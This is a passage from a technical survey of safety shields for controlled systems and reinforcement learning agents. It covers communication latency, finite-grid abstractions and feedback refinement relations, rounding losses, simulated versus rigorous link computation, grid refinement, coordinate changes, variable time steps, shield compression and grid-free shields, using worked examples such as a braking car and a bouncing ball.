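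Akbarzadeh and colleagues consider systems with random noise and independent packet losses, so they guarantee safety with a certain probability over a finite number of steps. If each packet is lost with probability p, the probability of h losses in a row within N steps is at most (N − h + 1)pʰ. With p = 0.1, h = 3 and N = 100, this bound is 9.8%. Raising h to 5 lowers it to about 0.1%. These figures bound only the probability that the buffer runs out. The probability of an accident also depends on the noise and on the inputs in the buffer. The method assumes a constant delay for readings and works in discrete time, so it does not cover the motion between steps.

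*Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) covers networks that can lose readings as well as commands. When a reading is missing, the controller uses its model to estimate the state. The guaranteed probability of safety depends on the delay and the loss rates.

### Delayed games in continuous time

Larsen and Zimmermann extend delayed control to timed games, in which players may act at any moment and clocks determine which moves are available. They prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether the controller can win if any number of its actions may be waiting in the queue, even when there is no opponent. Like Cassez and colleagues, they simulate a computer with two counters, but they store the counters' values in the queue, so a larger value needs more waiting actions within the same second.

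The problem becomes decidable if the number of waiting actions is bounded. One algorithm converts the game into an ordinary timed game that existing tools can solve, but it runs in doubly exponential time. A shield with a fixed sampling period and a bounded latency meets this condition because it adds only one action per period and each action waits for a bounded time.

*Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) solves a continuous-time game in which defenders must catch attackers before they reach a target. Each defender knows its own position but sees the others' positions τ seconds late. An attacker with top speed s may be anywhere within sτ of where the defender sees it. For each of these possible positions, the usual theory gives the region the attacker can reach before the defender catches it. The union of these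 regions is called the attack region. If it touches the target, the attacker wins.

Although the defenders are faster than the attackers, the delay keeps them from knowing exactly where the attackers are now. A defender can at best reach the place where the attacker was τ seconds ago, so Zhao and colleagues require the defender's capture radius to be larger than sτ, where s is the attacker's speed. If the attacker moves at 2 m/s and the delay is half a second, the capture radius must be more than one metre. With a smaller radius, the defender could follow the attacker's old positions forever without catching it.

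## Shields computed on a finite grid of states

Under latency, a shield must choose one action that is safe in every state the system may have reached. A shield that looks up its decisions in a table must likewise choose one action that is safe in every state in a grid cell, even when its reading is current and exact, because those states share one table entry. A table is useful because a computer can fill it in even when nobody can write the system's winning region as a formula. The computer does this by replacing the continuous game with a finite one, which control engineers call a finite abstraction.

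### Building the finite game

Suppose each cell for the car covers 2 metres of distance and 1 m/s of speed. A grid that extends to 200 metres and 30 m/s then has 3,000 cells. The computation works as follows:

1. Call a cell acceptable if every state in it is safe.
2. For each cell C and action a, draw a link from C to C′ if the system can start somewhere in C, hold a for one period and end somewhere in C′.
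3. Remove every unacceptable cell, and every cell in which each action has at least one link to a removed cell.
4. Repeat step 3 until it removes nothing more.
5. In each remaining cell, allow the actions whose links all lead to remaining cells.

This method also found the winning region for the drone among buildings, but here it works on cells that each stand for many states. The remaining cells form the largest set in which the controller can stay forever, so the shield is the most permissive one for this finite game. It is usually less permissive than the real system would allow, because in each round the opponent in the finite game chooses both the disturbance and where in the cell the system is, even if the previous move left the system somewhere else in that cell.

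The designer must also decide how to treat states outside the grid. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for building such shields that lets the user declare all of these states safe or unsafe. In its main example, a player must keep a ball bouncing. Calling the outside states safe is reasonable there, because a very high or fast ball will not stop bouncing soon. For the car, this would be a serious mistake. If the grid ends at 30 m/s, accelerating from 29.5 m/s takes the car outside it, so the shield would allow the car to accelerate even a few metres from the line.

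### Why safety carries over to the real system

Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, give conditions under which a controller for the finite game also works on the real system. Relate each state x to every cell that contains it. This is a feedback refinement relation if two conditions hold for every state x and every cell C related to it:

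- Any action that the finite game offers in C is available in x.
- If such an action can take the system from x to x′, then C has a link under that action to every cell related to x′.

In the proof for a safety shield, suppose the state x is in a remaining cell C and the shield passes an allowed action a. The first condition ensures that the system can carry out a. Let x′ be the state at the next reading and C′ the cell where the shield looks it up. The second condition ensures that C links to C′ under a. The shield allows a only if all its links from C lead to remaining cells, so C′ is a remaining cell. Every state in C′ is therefore safe, and the shield allows at least one action there, so the argument repeats for the next period.

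Reissig and colleagues developed these conditions because the older ones, called alternating simulation relations, place too few requirements on the finite game. Under them, the real controller may have to translate each action of the finite game into a different one, depending on the exact state. It may also have to run the finite game alongside the real system, which takes a lot of computing resources when the game has millions of cells and billions of links. A feedback refinement relation avoids both problems because the controller needs only the current cell. Reissig and colleagues also prove a converse, that if every controller that works with the finite game keeps its behaviour on the real system when given only the cell, then the relation must be a feedback refinement relation.

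*CSymPlan* (2026), a planning method for robot arms with many joints, relies on the same two conditions and also requires the grid to approximate the safe set conservatively. Step 1 of the procedure above meets this requirement by accepting a cell only if all of it is safe.

The same framework handles sensor errors. If the speed reading can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the shield may look up a car travelling at 20.95 m/s in the cell for 21 to 22 m/s. The designer must therefore relate each state to every cell that its sensor reading could fall in. The entry for 20 to 21 m/s must then suit every car travelling between 19.9 and 21.1 m/s.

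Reissig and colleagues show that treating the sensor error as a disturbance to the motion can fail. In their example, a sensor confuses two states, b and c, that need different inputs to reach a goal. If the model treats the error as a random jump between b and c, the controller still receives the true state after each jump and applies the right input. In reality, the system can stay in c while the sensor keeps reporting b, so the controller applies the wrong input forever.

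### Spurious and missing links

A link is spurious if the opponent can use it in the finite game but the real system cannot follow it from its actual state. Spurious links make the shield less permissive, because it has to guard against motions that cannot happen. A missing link is a real motion that the finite game leaves out. Missing links violate the second condition, so the shield may allow an action that takes the system into a cell with no safe action, or directly into an unsafe state.

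Even links that each describe a real motion can combine into an impossible one. Suppose the lowest row of the car's grid covers all speeds from 0 to 1 m/s, so it includes parked cars. A car 5 centimetres from the line at 0.9 m/s needs 10 centimetres to stop, so the cell nearest the line is lost. A car 2.05 metres from the line at the same speed stops at 1.95 metres, inside the lost cell, so the second cell is lost too. The same argument removes the third cell and then the rest of the row. Every braking car ends up in this row, so the game has no safe cells.

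A real car in this row stops within 12.5 centimetres and stays there. But in the finite game, a parked car shares its cell with moving ones, so the opponent can set it moving again in every round. Giving parked cars their own cells, with speed exactly zero, fixes this. Smaller cells would not help, because as long as parked and moving cars share a cell, the opponent can always choose a car close enough to the cell's edge to cross it.

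### One step of the car

With the exact formula and T = 0.5 s, the shield allows a car at 20 m/s to accelerate from 65.375 metres. Now suppose the designer fills in the table by applying the formula to the worst corner of each cell, which has the shortest distance and the highest speed. A car at exactly 20 m/s is in the row for 20 to 21 m/s, so the table treats it as if it were travelling at 21 m/s. The required distance becomes

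21 × 0.5 + 0.25 + 22²/8 = 71.25 metres,

which is 5.875 metres more. Rounding the distance down to the near edge of the cell can cost up to 2 metres more, so the grid may delay permission to accelerate by up to 7.875 metres. If the edges are at even distances, the first cell that allows acceleration begins at 72 metres, and the delay is 6.625 metres.

For a car at 20.99 m/s, rounding the speed up to 21 m/s, the top of its row, adds almost nothing to the required distance. A sensor error of 0.1 m/s raises the worst-case speed to 21.1 m/s and the required distance to about 71.85 metres.

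### Rounding in every period

Using the worst corner gives a sound table for the car only because an exact formula is available. Without a formula, the computer has to solve the finite game, which rounds the state again after every period.

Suppose the car brakes from a cell in the row for 20 to 21 m/s. Each period of braking reduces its speed by 2 m/s, so it moves down exactly two rows. In the first period it covers up to 10 metres, which is five whole cells, so it loses nothing to rounding. In the second it covers up to 9 metres, which in the worst case takes it to the middle of a cell. The opponent in the game can then move it to the near edge of that cell, so it loses a metre. This happens in every second period, for a total loss of 5 metres, and the car loses almost 2 more when it stops.

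The table compares the results for a car at exactly 20 m/s, with cell edges at even distances and separate cells for parked cars.

| How the shield decides | Braking allowed from | Acceleration allowed from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 50 m | 65.375 m |
| Exact formula at the worst corner of the cell | 56 m | 72 m |
| Finite game | 62 m | 84 m |

Solving the finite game delays acceleration by 18.625 metres, more than twice the largest loss from rounding once. All the game's links are correct, and the shield is sound. The loss comes entirely from the fact that the game discards the car's place within its cell after each period.

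The accumulated loss can also make a task look impossible. Brorholt (2022), in *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, studied a random walk in which a player must cover a distance of 1 before time 1. A fast step covers at least 0.13 and takes at most 0.09, so eight fast steps always reach the goal by time 0.72. The shield still had no safe action at the start on grids with cells of 0.1 or 0.05, but it had one with cells of 0.02.

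With cells of 0.05, rounding reduces the distance covered by a fast step from 0.13 to 0.10 and increases the time from 0.09 to 0.10. The player then needs ten steps, which use up all the time. With cells of 0.02, rounding gives a distance of 0.12 and a time of 0.10, so nine steps are enough and leave time to spare.

Rounding provides some protection against disturbances that the model leaves out. When the car accelerates from the cell that begins at 84 metres, in the worst case it ends the period 73.25 metres from the line, in a cell that begins at 72. A gust could push it 1.25 metres closer without changing its cell, as long as its speed stayed in the same row. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) generalizes this idea. It takes a controller computed for a system without disturbances and calculates, for each state and input, how large a disturbance can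 be before the controller loses its guarantee.

### Finding the links rigorously

To avoid missing a link, the computer must find every cell that the system can reach from anywhere in the current one. Reissig and colleagues do this with one simulation per cell and action, starting at the cell's centre. A growth bound then gives an upper limit on how far any other possible run from that cell can be from the simulated one at the end of the period.

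Let r be the vector of half-widths of the cell, and let w bound the disturbance in each variable. L is a matrix that bounds how the rate of change of each variable depends on the others. At the end of the period, every run that started in the cell is within

r′ = e^(LT) r + ∫₀ᵀ e^(Ls) w ds

of the simulated one, variable by variable. The computer draws a box with half-widths r′ around the end point of the simulation and links the cell to every cell that the box touches.

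The moving car has no disturbance, and a car that is 0.5 m/s faster travels 0.25 metres further in half a second. The half-width in distance therefore grows from 1 metre to 1.25 metres, while the half-width in speed stays at 0.5 m/s. This is the smallest box that contains every state the car can reach, but it also includes combinations that no car reaches, such as the lowest speed with the greatest distance. These combinations can add spurious links but cannot remove real ones. A designer can reduce the number of spurious links without changing the grid by splitting each cell into smaller boxes for this calculation only.

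The method is fast enough for systems with few variables. Reissig and colleagues used it for a vehicle that had to patrol between two regions of a maze without touching the walls. The state was the vehicle's position and direction. With about 91,000 cells and 49 combinations of speed and steering, the computer found more than 37 million links in 2.25 seconds.

The bound requires smooth dynamics between readings, so a ball that might bounce during the period needs a more general method, which can take far longer.

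### Simulating from a few points per cell

In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues replaced the rigorous calculation with ordinary simulation. They place n evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, simulate each action from every point for one period, and draw a link to each cell where a simulation ends. If the outcome is partly random, they either sample the random quantity in the same way or use its worst value. They call this the barbaric method, a term they credit to the computer scientist Oded Maler.

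This method finds only real links, but it can miss links from states between the points. For the moving car, the four corners of a cell would be enough, because the worst outcome always comes from one of them. The bouncing ball is harder, because a ball starting at one point may bounce just before the next reading while a ball starting at a neighbouring point is still falling.

The first experiment tested how many links the method finds. It simulated one random action from each of 100 million random states of the ball and counted how often the result matched a link in the finite game. With three points per dimension and cells no larger than 1, more than 99% matched. Adding points improved the match more than shrinking the cells did. However, an average over random states is weak evidence about the few states near the boundary where one missing link can cause a failure.

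The second experiment therefore tested the shields themselves. The player decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The player loses if the ball comes almost to rest on the ground. An agent that chose its actions at random played a million episodes under each shield, because a trained agent might already behave safely and so never test the shield. For comparison, Brorholt and colleagues also built shields with JuliaReach, a tool that overestimates the set of reachable states and so misses no links.

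| Cell size | How the links were found | Time to build | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.02 | 16 points per dimension | 11 min 3 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 2 points per dimension | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | No unsafe run |
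| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Start state declared unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

At a cell size of 0.02, using two points per dimension missed enough links to make the shield unsound, while tests with four points found no failures. With the coarser time step, the rigorous tool overestimated the ball's motion so much that no safe strategy seemed to exist from the start, and at a cell size of 0.02 it could not prove that one existed either.

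The choice is therefore between a shield that takes 19 minutes to compute and passed every test, and one that takes 41 hours and has a proof. A million episodes without a failure imply, at 99% confidence, that fewer than about five in a million are unsafe. This is strong evidence that the tested shield is safe for a random agent on this model, but a learning agent may visit a state with a missing link far more often than a random one.

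### When more points remove the shield

Brorholt and colleagues suggest that the method works well partly because a finite abstraction is often robust to small errors. Its spurious links already make the shield cautious, so missing a few real ones may do no harm. Brorholt had made the same suggestion in the thesis after comparing two shields for the ball, one computed with 16 points per cell and the other with 256. They differed in only 88 of 520,000 cells, and the shield with 256 points was more restrictive. The comparison shows that the result had nearly converged, but it does not show that the remaining errors are harmless.

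Results for an industrial voltage converter show that the two kinds of error need not cancel. The converter raises 10 volts to 15, and the shield must keep the output within half a volt of the target. With cells of 0.05 and two points per dimension, the method produced a shield that passed all the tests. With three or four points, it found no safe action at the start. The extra points can only have added real links, so the first shield apparently existed only because the method had missed some. The finite game therefore could not justify the shield's success in the tests, which may have been luck. With cells of 0.02, the method produced a shield for every number of points tried.

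The remaining two systems also needed finer grids. For car-following, the start state counted as unsafe with cells of size 1, but cells of size 0.5 gave a shield. For an oil pump that must keep the volume in a tank within limits, the cell size had to be reduced from 0.2 to 0.1. This raised the number of cells from 280,000 to 1.1 million, and with four points per dimension the computation took more than five hours. No test found an unsafe run with any of these shields.

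The 2025 tool automates the method for a wide range of models, including ones in which the time between decisions varies. It simulates each action until the controller's next decision, however long that takes. Since the tool cannot easily identify the random quantities in a model, it draws them at random and repeats each simulation a chosen number of times, so it is more likely to miss rare outcomes than systematic sampling would be. Brorholt and colleagues found no unsafe runs in 10,000 trials of each of four models. That is only enough trials to show, with 99% confidence, that fewer than about one run in 1,900 is unsafe for each model.

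They also warn that leaving a variable out of the grid to save memory may make the shield unsound. The tool gives such a variable its initial value in every simulation. This is harmless if the variable only counts costs, but if it affects the motion, the finite game describes a different system.

### What the shields cost the agents

The car-following agent of Brorholt and colleagues had an average cost of 6912 with a pre-shield and 11371 with a post-shield that chose at random among the safe actions. When the post-shield followed the agent's preferences instead, the cost rose slightly to 11493, presumably because the agent had formed those preferences without the shield.

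In Brorholt's experiments with the ball, a shield that rarely intervened still caused most of an agent's swings. A pre-shielded agent needed about 37 swings to keep the ball bouncing for two minutes. An agent trained without a shield, but with a large penalty for failure, needed 39.5 and still failed about six times in a thousand runs. Adding a shield to that agent after training prevented the failures but raised the number of swings to 64. The shield changed only 3.4% of the agent's decisions, but at ten decisions a second that is about 41 swings, roughly two thirds of the total. An agent that left every swing to the shield needed 69.

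A coarse grid can also raise the cost of a pre-shielded agent. In the random walk, an unshielded agent with only a small penalty for failure achieved a lower cost than the pre-shielded one, although after the shortest training it ran out of time in 9% of its runs. Part of its advantage came from accepting this risk. Brorholt suggests that the grid may also have contributed, because the shield used cells of 0.02 and cells of 0.005 would have allowed more actions.

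### Covering the time between readings

The proof for the finite game covers only the states at the readings, as does the definition of safety that Brorholt and colleagues use. In the thesis, the ball can fly through cells where no action is safe, provided that it isn't in one when the next decision is due. Passing through such a cell is harmless if the cell is unsafe only because a decision there would come at a bad moment, but not if it contains an actual collision.

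One solution is to make the model record violations. In the 2025 version of the ball, a bounce that is too weak sends the ball to a special state called Stop, which it never leaves, so a violation between two decisions is still visible at the next one. A permanent flag set on contact would do the same for a robot that clips a pillar between readings. With simulated links, however, the flag helps only if at least one simulated run hits the pillar.

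Another solution is to keep the check at the readings but make it stricter. Das, Sawarkar and Jagtap (2026), in *Scalable and Approximation-Free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler–Lagrange Systems*, do this for a point whose velocity is the input. They shrink the region where the point must stay, and enlarge every obstacle, by

δ = ūT/2 + η,

where ū is the largest speed, T is the sampling period and η is the width of a cell. At any moment during a hold, either the last reading or the next one is at most T/2 away. The point is therefore within ūT/2 of a position that the finite game has checked.

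The second term accounts for the grid. Das and colleagues count a cell as part of an obstacle only if it lies entirely inside the enlarged obstacle, so a permitted cell may overlap the enlarged obstacle by almost its own width. The term is more cautious than necessary for the outer boundary, because they accept only cells that lie entirely inside the smaller region.

For the robot that passes a pillar at 4 m/s with a reading every 0.1 s, cells 0.1 metres wide give a margin of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 metres. A straight path between two readings on the pillar's edge cuts only 2 centimetres into the pillar, so most of the margin is unnecessary here. A shorter period and smaller cells would reduce it, but both make the finite game harder to solve. The car's shield needs no such margin, because the car never moves away from the line.

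For systems with more complicated dynamics, earlier margins of this kind grew with the system's Lipschitz constant and could be very large. Das and colleagues avoid this by solving the finite game for the centre of a moving ball instead of for the robot. A second controller keeps the robot inside the ball, and the designer tightens the task by the ball's radius as well as by δ. The ball has simple dynamics and no separate speed variables, so the finite game is much smaller. For a two-joint robot arm, the computation took 2.2 seconds, compared with 1,394 seconds for a standard grid method that used the full dynamics.

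The extra margins reduced the number of cells from which the controller could complete its task by 3% for a pendulum and by 15% for the arm. A smaller ball would waste less space, but the second controller can keep the robot inside it only if the ball moves slowly. For the pendulum, a radius of 0.018 radians let the ball move at the pendulum's full speed of 0.1 radians per second, while a radius of 0.01 limited it to about a tenth of that. The guarantee also assumes that the second controller reacts continuously, so on a computer that controller would need a margin for its own sampling period.

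## Refining the grid, the coordinates and the time step

In the finite game, a car at 20 m/s may accelerate only from 84 metres or more, although accelerating is safe from 65.375 metres. The 18.625-metre difference is due only to rounding, and it can be recovered by making the game more precise so that it forbids fewer safe actions, which engineers call abstraction refinement. Refinement cannot help between 50 and 65.375 metres, where accelerating for a whole period is unsafe and only a shorter period would help. Latency also sets a limit that refinement cannot remove. With one period of latency and an acceleration already queued, accelerating from less than 81.5 metres cannot be justified, however fine the grid.

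### The price of smaller cells

The simplest refinement is to halve every cell in both directions. With T = 0.5 s and the grid otherwise as before, the finite game gives these thresholds for a car at 20 m/s.

| Cell size | Moving cells | Braking allowed from | Acceleration allowed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m by 1 m/s | 3,000 | 62 m | 84 m |
| 1 m by 0.5 m/s | 12,000 | 56 m | 77 m |
| 0.5 m by 0.25 m/s | 48,000 | 55.5 m | 71 m |
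| 0.25 m by 0.125 m/s | 192,000 | 52.75 m | 68.25 m |
| Exact formula | none | 50 m | 65.375 m |

Each halving of the cell width removes roughly half of the remaining loss for acceleration and quadruples the number of cells. With n state variables, each halving multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ, which is 16 for four variables and 4,096 for twelve.

The computing time can grow faster still. Meyer, Girard and Witrant (2017), in *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models*, measured it on a model of four heated rooms in a ring, where each temperature had to stay within its own range. They solved one game for the whole building, then a small game for each room, with a state containing only the temperatures of that room and its two neighbours. In each small game, they assumed that the other controllers keep their rooms within range, which those controllers'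 own games guarantee.

| Intervals per room | Cells | Time, one game | Safe cells, one game | Time, four small games | Safe cells, four small games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 625 | 1.8 s | 84% | 0.17 s | none |
| 10 | 10,000 | 64 s | 89% | 0.46 s | 87% |
| 20 | 160,000 | 6,044 s | 91% | 2.87 s | 90% |

For the single game with three settings per heater, the second halving multiplied the computation time by 94 and raised the share of safe cells by less than two percentage points. Adding a fourth setting tripled the computation time on the finest grid, to more than five hours, and added no safe cells.

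The small games recovered almost the same set in a tiny fraction of the time, but only when the grid was fine enough. Each game had to include the neighbouring rooms' temperatures, because with only its own room's temperature, no cell was safe on any of the three grids. For a ring of 20 rooms with ten intervals each, the full grid would have 10²⁰ cells, but the overlapping games took 3.04 seconds and found every cell safe.

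### When the cells and the period do not match

A designer could also shorten the period without changing the cells. A shorter period lets a real car accelerate closer to the line, but it can make the shield worse on the original grid of 2 metres by 1 m/s.

| Period | Acceleration is safe from | Finite game allows it from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 51.5 m | never |
| 0.25 s | 57.6 m | 90 m |
| 0.5 s | 65.4 m | 84 m |
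| 1 s | 81.5 m | 94 m |

In 0.05 seconds, braking lowers the speed by only 0.2 m/s. A car near the top of its speed row is therefore still in that row at the next reading, but it has travelled about a metre and may have entered the next cell. The opponent in the finite game can then put the car back at the top of the row and repeat this until it reaches the line. Braking therefore can't guarantee that the car reaches a lower speed row, so only the cells of parked cars count as safe.

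One period of braking must take every car out of its row, so BT must be at least the height of the row. Here the period must be at least 0.25 seconds. At exactly 0.25 seconds, the car drops one row per period, but the game rounds its distance twice as often as it would at 0.5 seconds, so the total loss is larger.

A longer period means fewer roundings, but the car must hold each action for longer, and runs that start in the same cell have more time to spread out. Cars that start in one cell occupy 2.5 metres of road after half a second and 3 metres after a second. In systems where small differences grow exponentially, one cell soon links to many others. The best period therefore depends on the cells, and of these four periods it is 0.5 seconds.

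### Splitting only the cells that fail

Most of a uniform fine grid covers states where a coarse one would do. Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications*, use several grids at once, which they call layers. Each layer has cells twice as wide as the one below it and a period twice as long, so that the system has time to leave the larger cells. Their algorithm starts from the safe set and works as follows:

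1. On the coarsest layer, find the cells from which some action, held for that layer's period, is certain to end in the current set.
2. For the states that these cells do not cover, try the next finer layer, and continue down to the finest.
3. Join the cells found on all layers. If the result is smaller than the current set, make it the current set and return to step 1.

The algorithm computes the links of a cell only when it first needs them. An earlier version solved the whole game on the coarsest layer before moving to the next, so it could use coarse cells only where they alone kept the system safe. In the new version, a coarse cell may lead to a safe fine cell.

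The difference showed in a test in which a point circles the origin among obstacles and the controller adjusts the circle's radius. The older version used the coarsest cells only in a small region, while the new one used them almost everywhere, with finer cells around the obstacles and at the outer boundary, and ran twice as fast. The guarantee covers only the readings, and Hsu and colleagues assume that cells and periods leave no gaps between readings. The controller holds its actions longest in the largest cells, so the unchecked time between readings is also longest there.

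The car's grid would need fine cells along the whole braking curve down to the line, not just near 84 metres, because rounding losses add up while the car brakes.

A second method finds the cells to split by working backwards from a goal. In Meyer and Dimarogonas (2017), *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis*, the designer specifies a sequence of coarse cells that the system must visit, one per reading. The algorithm counts the whole last cell as valid, then works back one cell at a time, marking as valid any parts from which one held action is certain to reach the valid part of the next cell. If a cell has no valid parts, the algorithm takes the coarsest cell checked so far, splits its invalid parts in two along every axis, and updates the valid parts of the cells before it.

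Their example is the cooling of an eight-room building over two hours, with a reading every 30 minutes. For one pair of rooms, the algorithm split the second-to-last cell into four parts, one of which was valid. It then split the cell before that, but no part could reach the single valid one. So it returned to the second-to-last cell and split the three invalid parts into twelve. Five of these were valid, and with them as targets, all four parts of the earlier cell became valid.

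Meyer and Dimarogonas divided the building into five overlapping subsystems and refined each separately, which took 36 seconds. Without this division, the same algorithm had not finished after 64 hours. They also counted how often each approach has to compute a set of reachable states:

| Approach | One model of the building | Five subsystems |
|---|---|---|
| Finest cells everywhere | 6.55 × 10²⁰ | 544,000 |
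| Splitting only where needed | up to 6.74 × 10¹⁵ | 9,933 |

A permissive shield would take more computation than this. The algorithm stops at the first valid action it finds for a cell, whereas a permissive shield needs all of them. The task is also to follow a fixed sequence of cells for four steps, which makes refinement easier than if the system had to stay safe forever. The algorithm may never finish if the subsystems affect each other strongly, because it treats the influence of the others on each subsystem as a disturbance.

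### Coordinates that follow the motion

Rounding does the most damage when the system moves diagonally across the cells. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) therefore define the grid in new coordinates. To find a cell's links, they translate its states back into the original coordinates, run the model for one period, and translate the results into the new coordinates. They prove that a shield safe for the new grid is also safe for the original system.

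Their simplest example is a point that circles the origin, with a round obstacle in the middle. There is nothing to control, and a point that starts outside the obstacle stays on its circle, so it never hits the obstacle. On a square grid with cells of width 1 and a period of 1.2 seconds, the central cells are lost from the start because the obstacle touches them. Each of the other cells contains a state that leads to a cell already lost, so no safe cells remain. In polar coordinates the radius never changes, so a point outside the obstacle's rings of cells stays outside them, and the algorithm removes no more cells after its first marking. Smaller square cells might also have produced a shield, but with much more computation.

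They tested the idea on three systems with real choices:

| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | Angle and radius | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | Energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | Angle and adjusted angular velocity | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

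The ball gains most from a change of coordinates because its mechanical energy changes only at a bounce or a hit. The choice of the second coordinate matters because energy and height together do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling, and a grid over those two had no safe cells.

Brorholt and colleagues knew of no useful constant quantity for the pole, so they first estimated the shape of the safe region. A grid of 20 by 20 cells gave no shield in the original coordinates, but the cells that survived three rounds of the game showed roughly where the region's boundaries were. They fitted a cubic curve p(θ) midway between the upper and lower boundaries and replaced the angular velocity ω with ω − p(θ). The boundaries are flatter in these coordinates, and a grid with the same number of cells gave a shield.

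The grid sizes were chosen so that the old and new shields looked similar in a plot, and each shield in a pair allows something the other forbids. The experiments therefore measure the savings in cells and time but not the share of safe states recovered. Agents trained in the original coordinates did better under the new shields in all three tasks. For example, the satellite's score, which counts the destinations it reached, rose from 0.79 to 1.50. Without a shield it was 1.12, so the original shield had lowered the score considerably.

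For the car, the obvious coordinate of this kind is the reserve h. Braking leaves h unchanged, so a braking car stays in its h interval and loses nothing to rounding. With cells of 2 metres in h and 1 m/s in v, the game allows braking from exactly 50 metres and acceleration from 68, compared with 62 and 84 on the old grid. The new grid also fixes the problem with short periods. At T = 0.05 s, it allows acceleration from 52 metres, whereas the old grid had no safe cells for moving cars. But anyone who knows h already has the exact formula and does not need the grid. The method is more useful when a designer knows a quantity that changes little, such as energy, but not the winning region.

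### Choosing how long to hold each action

A fixed period has to suit every part of the state space. *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (Janssens, Banse and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the controller choose a duration with each action. The finite game treats "steer left for 0.2 seconds" and "steer left for 0.5 seconds" as different actions with separate links. Reissig and colleagues' conditions for carrying a controller over to the real system still hold, because the links for each action cover all the states the system can reach after that duration.

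One long step is often more precise than two short ones, even with the same input, because the two-step calculation rounds the state halfway. In an illustration by Janssens and colleagues, two steps of length τ could end in 12 cells, three of which touched an obstacle, while a single step of 2τ could end in only four, none of which touched it.

They tested the method on two tasks in which a system must reach a target. In the first, a motor has to swing a pendulum from hanging down to upright. No controller existed on their grid with a fixed step of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 seconds, but one did exist when it could choose among all five steps. In the second, a vehicle drove through a maze. Of the fixed steps 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, only 0.3 worked, with a guaranteed arrival time of 138.6 seconds. Letting the controller choose among all four reduced the guaranteed time to 97.2 seconds.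 The vehicle used long steps where it had room and short ones for tight manoeuvres.

Using four durations makes the game larger because it quadruples the number of action choices in each cell, although the number of cells stays the same. The paper compares the quality of the controllers but not the time needed to compute them. Its tasks end when the system reaches the target. They require the system to be clear of obstacles only at the end of each step, so a long step again needs a separate check of the motion during the step.

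The rigorous bound on reachable states becomes too loose over long times, so Janssens and colleagues replaced it with simulations from sample points to use still longer steps, up to 1.9 seconds. The calculated arrival time fell to 94.1 seconds, but this figure is no longer a guarantee.

If the shield can hold an action for either 0.05 or 0.5 seconds on the car's original grid, it can brake in long steps, which avoids braking without progress, and accelerate in short ones, which use up little distance. The finite game then allows a short acceleration from 74 metres. The threshold was 84 metres with only the long step, and the car could never accelerate with only the short step.

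### Compressing the finished shield

A fine grid also takes up memory on the machine that runs the shield. Neighbouring cells usually allow the same actions, so *Uppaal Coshy* includes an algorithm that merges them into larger boxes without changing any decision. Brorholt and colleagues start from one cell and extend it along one axis at a time. An extension is legal under three conditions:

- All cells in the enlarged box allow the same actions.
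- The box does not overlap one that the algorithm has already finished.
- It does not cut a neighbouring region so that the remainder is no longer a single box.

When the box can't be extended further along any axis, the algorithm fixes it and starts on another cell. It then stores the boxes as a decision tree, which finds the allowed actions through a series of tests, such as whether the speed is below 12. The algorithm is greedy, so it may not find the smallest possible set of boxes.

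| System | Cells | Time to build the shield | Boxes | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 | 0.1 s |

The figure for the ball slightly overstates the method's benefit, because half of the cells describe a ball that has already stopped and allow no action. The shield still shrank by a factor of about 480. For the car, each speed row contains at most four stretches of road, where the shield allows no action, only braking, braking and coasting, or every action. The 3,000 cells in which the car is moving therefore fit into at most 120 boxes.

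Compression starts from the full table, so it does not make the game easier to solve, and it recovers no safe states. A change of coordinates can make the table smaller before compression. When Brorholt and colleagues gave the tool the ball's energy instead of its height, it built a shield with 1,300 cells in 5 seconds and compressed it to 79 boxes.

### Shields without a grid

Some systems have too many variables for any of these methods. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield for a simulated robot whose observations contain 30 numbers, 23 of them laser distance measurements. A grid with ten intervals per number would have 10³⁰ cells. The shield instead applies rules written in a temporal logic that can refer to real numbers and future steps. If the agent's action breaks a rule, a solver searches for an action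 that satisfies every rule, preferably one close to the original.

The rules may conflict, so that no action satisfies them all in some state. They are realizable if at least one action satisfies them whatever the shield observes and whatever its memory contains. Kim and colleagues check this before the robot runs. No algorithm can do so for every set of rules in this logic, but they prove that the check is possible when the current state and action fully determine the next values that matter to the rules.

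The check found faults that testing missed. The robot had to avoid collisions and could not repeat an action in the same place within a set number of steps, which kept it from going back and forth forever. A stricter limit leaves fewer permitted actions. With a limit of 100 steps and actions divided coarsely into 3 intervals, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 intervals it never ran out in these tests, but the check proved that states without a permitted action still existed.

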